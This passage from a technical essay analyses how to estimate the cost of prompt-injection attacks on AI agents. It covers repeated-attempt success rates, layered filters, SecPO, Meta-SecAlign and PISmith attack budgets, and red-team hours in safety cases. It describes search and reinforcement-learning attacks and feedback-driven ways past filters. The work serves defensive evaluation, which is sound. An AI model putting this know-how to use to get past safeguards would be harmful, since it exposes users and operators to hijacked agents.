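If the developer allows one run per day, the leaking channel takes 20 days, while guessing takes up to 2,870 years. If the limit applies to each sender, an attacker with 20 email addresses can read all 20 bits in a day, so the developer has to limit runs per secret. Replacing the code after every ten runs helps more, because the attacker then has at most a 1-in-1,024 chance with each code and needs at least 19 years for an even chance of success.

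### Routes around a secret

A hidden secret forces an attacker to guess it only if no attack can succeed without it. The successful attacks on Data Sentinel did not target its secret key, and the attack on MELON usually worked without knowledge of its hidden second run.

In the payment example, an attacker might change the account number on a payment after the user has supplied the code. This takes one run, however long the code is. To establish 20 bits as a lower bound for the whole system, the developer would have to show that no payment happens without the code, that untrusted text cannot change a payment once the user has authorised it, and that, apart from the stated leak, nothing the attacker sees depends on the code. All three are architectural claims, and the third is a form of noninterference.

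### Two filters in a row

Suppose that each of two filters lets through 10% of attacks. The share that passes both is

P(passes both) = P(passes the first) × P(passes the second, given that it passed the first).

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks pass both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% pass both, and the second filter adds nothing. If they have no misses in common, no attack passes both. The combined miss rate could therefore be anything from 0% to 10%.

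Detectors often share weaknesses. The forged bill that got past PIGuard, for example, may also get past any other detector that looks for instructions. But layers can also work better together than they would if they failed independently, since some texts that AutoDojo tuned to pass PIGuard no longer hijacked the agent. Only a test of the layers together can show which effect is stronger.

Even a correctly measured 1% pass rate is an average over the texts tried, and feedback can greatly reduce the attempts needed to find one that passes. If two filters each pass one text in 1,000 and fail independently, an attacker without feedback needs about a million attempts on average. If error messages reveal which filter blocked a text, and the attacker can adjust a separate part of the text for each filter, the attacker can work on one filter at a time and get past both in about 2,000 attempts.

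Independence between the layers matters much less when one of them is a rule in code that blocks the action. However, a mistake in one of the rule's assumptions, such as a wrong label, would remove that protection for every text at once.

### One attempt and many

A low success rate on a single attempt does not imply a high attack cost, though this is another common inference. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures mentioned earlier show why. In the table below, the middle column gives the measured attack success rates, and the last column gives the rates expected if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success.

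| Attempts | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

Sources disagree about where these figures come from. Narisetty and colleagues say they come from coding environments, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's system card for the model, which reports its safety tests, lists Gray Swan's benchmark for tool use separately from the tests of adaptive attackers on coding agents. The Decoder's attribution is more likely because the article also gives rates of up to 92% for Google's and OpenAI's models, which fits a benchmark shared between companies.

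To allow for cases of different difficulty, let case i have a chance pᵢ of success on each attempt. If the attempts on a case are independent, then

ASR@k = average over all cases of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

For a given average of the single-attempt success rates pᵢ, the success rate over repeated attempts is highest when all cases are equally hard, and lowest when attacks always succeed in a few cases and never in the rest. An average single-attempt rate of 4.7% could therefore mean anything from 4.7% to 99% after a hundred attempts. This range assumes that attempts are independent, and an attacker who learns from failures could exceed the rates calculated that way.

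The three measurements fit well with a simple model in which 63% of the cases have a 7.5% chance of success per attempt and the other 37% never succeed. This model gives rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63%. But we cannot tell from the measurements whether the other 37% are impossible. If each had a 1 in 2,000 chance per attempt, the rate would be only about two percentage points higher after 100 attempts, but after 1,000 it would be about 78% instead of 63%.

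Attack cost also depends on whether the attacker needs a particular victim. At a 4.7% success rate per attempt, an attacker who sends one injection to each of many users can expect about one success per 21 messages, while one who has to hijack a particular user's agent may still fail after a hundred. Since a message costs almost nothing, neither number offers much protection. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that a defence whose failure rate keeps rising with repetition reduces incidents but does not bound them.

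Newer models do much better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results on an indirect prompt injection benchmark, also by Gray Swan, from the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026:

| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
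| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |

These figures do not directly measure progress since Opus 4.5, because the tests and the numbers of attempts differ. For Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, the attack success rate was still at least ten times as high after 15 attempts as after one. At 0.2% per attempt, an attacker who does not mind which user is affected needs about 500 messages per success, and that many emails still cost little to send.

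An attack's success rate can depend as much on the setting as on the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the 3/n rule, that result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 2.3% on similar scenarios. For the earlier Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. An attack cost estimated from the coding environment would have been far too high for the graphical interface.

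### The cost of failed attacks

Few evaluations report attack cost in money, but *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does. It presents a method for training models to resist injection. The earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, rewards the model for answering the user rather than the injection, but also penalises it for moving away from the undefended model's behaviour on the same injected text. That behaviour is insecure, so the penalty works against the training. SecPO instead measures the penalty against the undefended model's behaviour on the text with the injection removed. It also trains on stronger injections, each the best of 240 attempts.

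Chen and colleagues attacked the trained models with Nasr and colleagues' search method, on 80 AgentDojo cases with up to 800 attempts per case. They report the cost of successful attacks only, and find that SecPO raised the mean from $5.92 to $34.90 compared with Meta-SecAlign. An attacker also pays for the failures. If k cases succeeded, with a mean cost of c dollars and a mean of n attempts, the total cost per success is

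[k × c + (80 − k) × 800 × c/n] / k.

This formula assumes that every failed case used all 800 attempts, and that a failed attempt cost as much as the average attempt in a successful case. The last two columns below use it. SecPO and Meta-SecAlign are both versions of Qwen3.6-27B.

| Target | Cases broken | Mean attempts, successes only | Mean cost, successes only | Median cost, successes only | Attempts per success, failures included | Cost per success, failures included |
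|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 65 | 26 | $0.88 | $0.43 | 211 | $7 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 63 | 109 | $5.92 | $2.56 | 325 | $18 |
| SecPO | 7 | 227 | $34.90 | $13.20 | 8,570 | $1,320 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 164 | $8.64 | $1.44 | 6,475 | $341 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | 70 | $2.68 | $0.91 | 159 | $6 |

SecPO raises the cost per successful attack about 75-fold over Meta-SecAlign when failed attacks are included, but only 5.9-fold when they are left out. Leaving out failures can also reverse a ranking. GPT-5.5 resisted far more attacks than Meta-SecAlign, yet the median successful attack against it cost less. This is because attacks on that model succeeded only in the easiest cases, and did so quickly.

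The $1,320 figure is a rough estimate. With seven successes in 80 cases, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 3.6% to 17.2%, or from about $3,300 down to $630 per success. The cost of a failed attempt is also uncertain. An attempt cost about 15 cents against SecPO but 5 cents against Meta-SecAlign. If failed attempts against SecPO also cost 5 cents, the estimate falls to about $490 per success.

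All these numbers are upper bounds, because an attacker could spend the money more efficiently. The median success against SecPO took 96 attempts, so an attacker who gave up on each case after 96 would still have had four of the seven successes. This would have taken at most 1,920 attempts per success, or about $295. Against GPT-5.5, stopping after 29 attempts would have produced five of the nine successes for at most $24 each. These cutoffs rely on hindsight, but an attacker could learn reasonable ones from a few trial cases.

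The price of the attacking model matters even more. Chen and colleagues also released a version of the search that uses cheaper models to write and judge the attacks. It costs less than $200 for all 80 cases even if every attempt fails, whereas the original would cost about $9,200 against SecPO under the assumptions above. If the cheaper version found the same seven attacks, the cost per success would fall below $29. It is uncertain whether it would, because the success rates in the table come from the original version.

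Chen and colleagues suggest that companies could keep attack costs up by having their strongest models refuse to write injections. They found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused, but Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models still complied. The cheap version of their attack uses a DeepSeek model as the judge. Refusals can therefore raise the cost only to the extent that the models that comply write worse attacks than the ones that refuse would.

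### The same defence under different attacks

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compares several attacks on one target, an 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model. The PISmith attack uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model. Almost every early attempt fails against a strong defence, so ordinary training settles on the few texts that happened to succeed and stops exploring. To counter this, PISmith rewards varied output while successes are rare, and gives each rare success up to five times the usual weight.

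The test covered 1,700 cases of question answering, summarising and similar tasks, without tools. The last column below shows total queries divided by the estimated number of cases broken. The estimate assumes that the share of all cases broken equals the average success rate over the 13 benchmarks. For the three attacks that use reinforcement learning, a case counts as broken if any of ten texts works.

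| Attack | Method | Total queries to the target | Average success rate | Queries per case broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | search | 82,110 | 11% | 440 |
| PAIR | search | 74,460 | 16% | 270 |
| Strategy | search | 194,140 | 21% | 540 |
| Vanilla GRPO | reinforcement learning | 32,000 | 13% | 145 |
| RL-Hammer | reinforcement learning | 47,000 | 70% | 39 |
| PISmith | reinforcement learning | 32,000 | 100% | 19 |

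The number of queries needed per case varies by a factor of almost 30 between attacks on the same defence. An evaluator who used only the three search attacks might have reported that breaking the defence takes hundreds of queries per case.

PISmith also uses most of its queries at the start. Training took 15,000 queries, after which a single text succeeded 87% of the time. Someone who wanted fewer than about 55 successes, and did not mind which cases they came from, would have used fewer queries with PAIR. Someone who obtained the trained model would need little more than one query per success. These counts leave out the computing power used for training, but anyone who copies the trained model doesn't need that either.

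More training data made the attacker stronger. When Yin and colleagues trained it on 300 examples from three benchmarks instead of 100 from one, its single-attempt success rate rose from 87% to 99%. Adding training tasks from a second agent benchmark raised its success rate within ten attempts against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo from 38% to 75%. The 38% therefore reflected the attacker's narrow training as well as the model's resistance.

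For some defences, another attack takes less effort than PISmith. Chen and colleagues tested PISmith on a version of Qwen3.6-27B that they had trained on strong injections with Meta-SecAlign's original loss. PISmith succeeded in 6.5% of cases, while the search method with up to 800 attempts succeeded in 60.9%. On the ordinary Meta-SecAlign version of the same model, both succeeded in about 94% of cases.

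The budget can change the result of a single method just as much. TAP averaged 48 queries per case in Yin and colleagues' test and succeeded 11% of the time. Chen and colleagues let it try up to 800 texts per case on a different benchmark, and it succeeded in 84.6% of cases against a Meta-SecAlign model of the same size. Evaluators should therefore report the lowest attack cost they found, along with the methods and budgets they tried.

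### Red-team hours in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Developers can also write one for safeguards against misuse, where the attacker is the user and wants, for example, help with a weapon. For such a case, they can estimate attack cost by hiring testers (a red team) to defeat the safeguards and recording how many hours this takes. They then compare these hours with the effort that malicious users are likely to make.

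Suppose the testers spend T hours in total without success. If successes occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of this result is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound on λ is then about 3/T, so the lower bound on the average time to a success is about T/3. After 3,000 hours without success, a developer could claim with 95% confidence that a success takes at least about 1,000 hours on average.

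If attackers succeed on average once per 1,000 hours of effort, someone who tries for ten hours has about a 1% chance of success, and about five of every 500 such people would succeed. If one of them publishes a method that also works for other requests, everybody else can copy it in minutes. A safety case therefore has to estimate how many people will try and how quickly the developer would notice and block a published method.

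The calculation also treats all hours as interchangeable. Ten people who spend 100 hours each on the same ideas may achieve less than one person who spends 1,000 hours learning how the safeguards respond. Success can come suddenly after a long period without progress, as it did in the reinforcement-learning attack on Data Sentinel. A constant success rate estimated from that period would be far too low.

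Testers may find a successful attack sooner or later than real attackers would, or miss it altogether. Those who know the design and face no account bans may succeed sooner than an outsider. Those who are paid by the hour, work to a deadline or lack expertise in the harmful subject may take longer, or miss what an expert would try. Testers who find a planted weakness may still be less capable than the strongest attackers.

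Red-team hours also become weaker evidence when tools improve. If software can test hundreds of texts overnight, a task that took a person 100 hours may take an attacker only an hour to set up. Chen and colleagues released a search method that cut the price of an automated test by a factor of about 46 without any change to the defended model. A safety case that relies on red-team hours should name the testers' tools and set a date or an event, such as the release of a stronger attack, after which the developer must repeat the test.

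Design limits can make the estimate of attack cost more reliable. If the best attack the testers found triggers 200 warnings before it succeeds, and the provider closes an account after five, the attack needs 40 accounts, and the developer can look up what they cost. But the figure applies only to that attack. An attacker who can first refine the text on a similar model with public weights may trigger no warnings at all.
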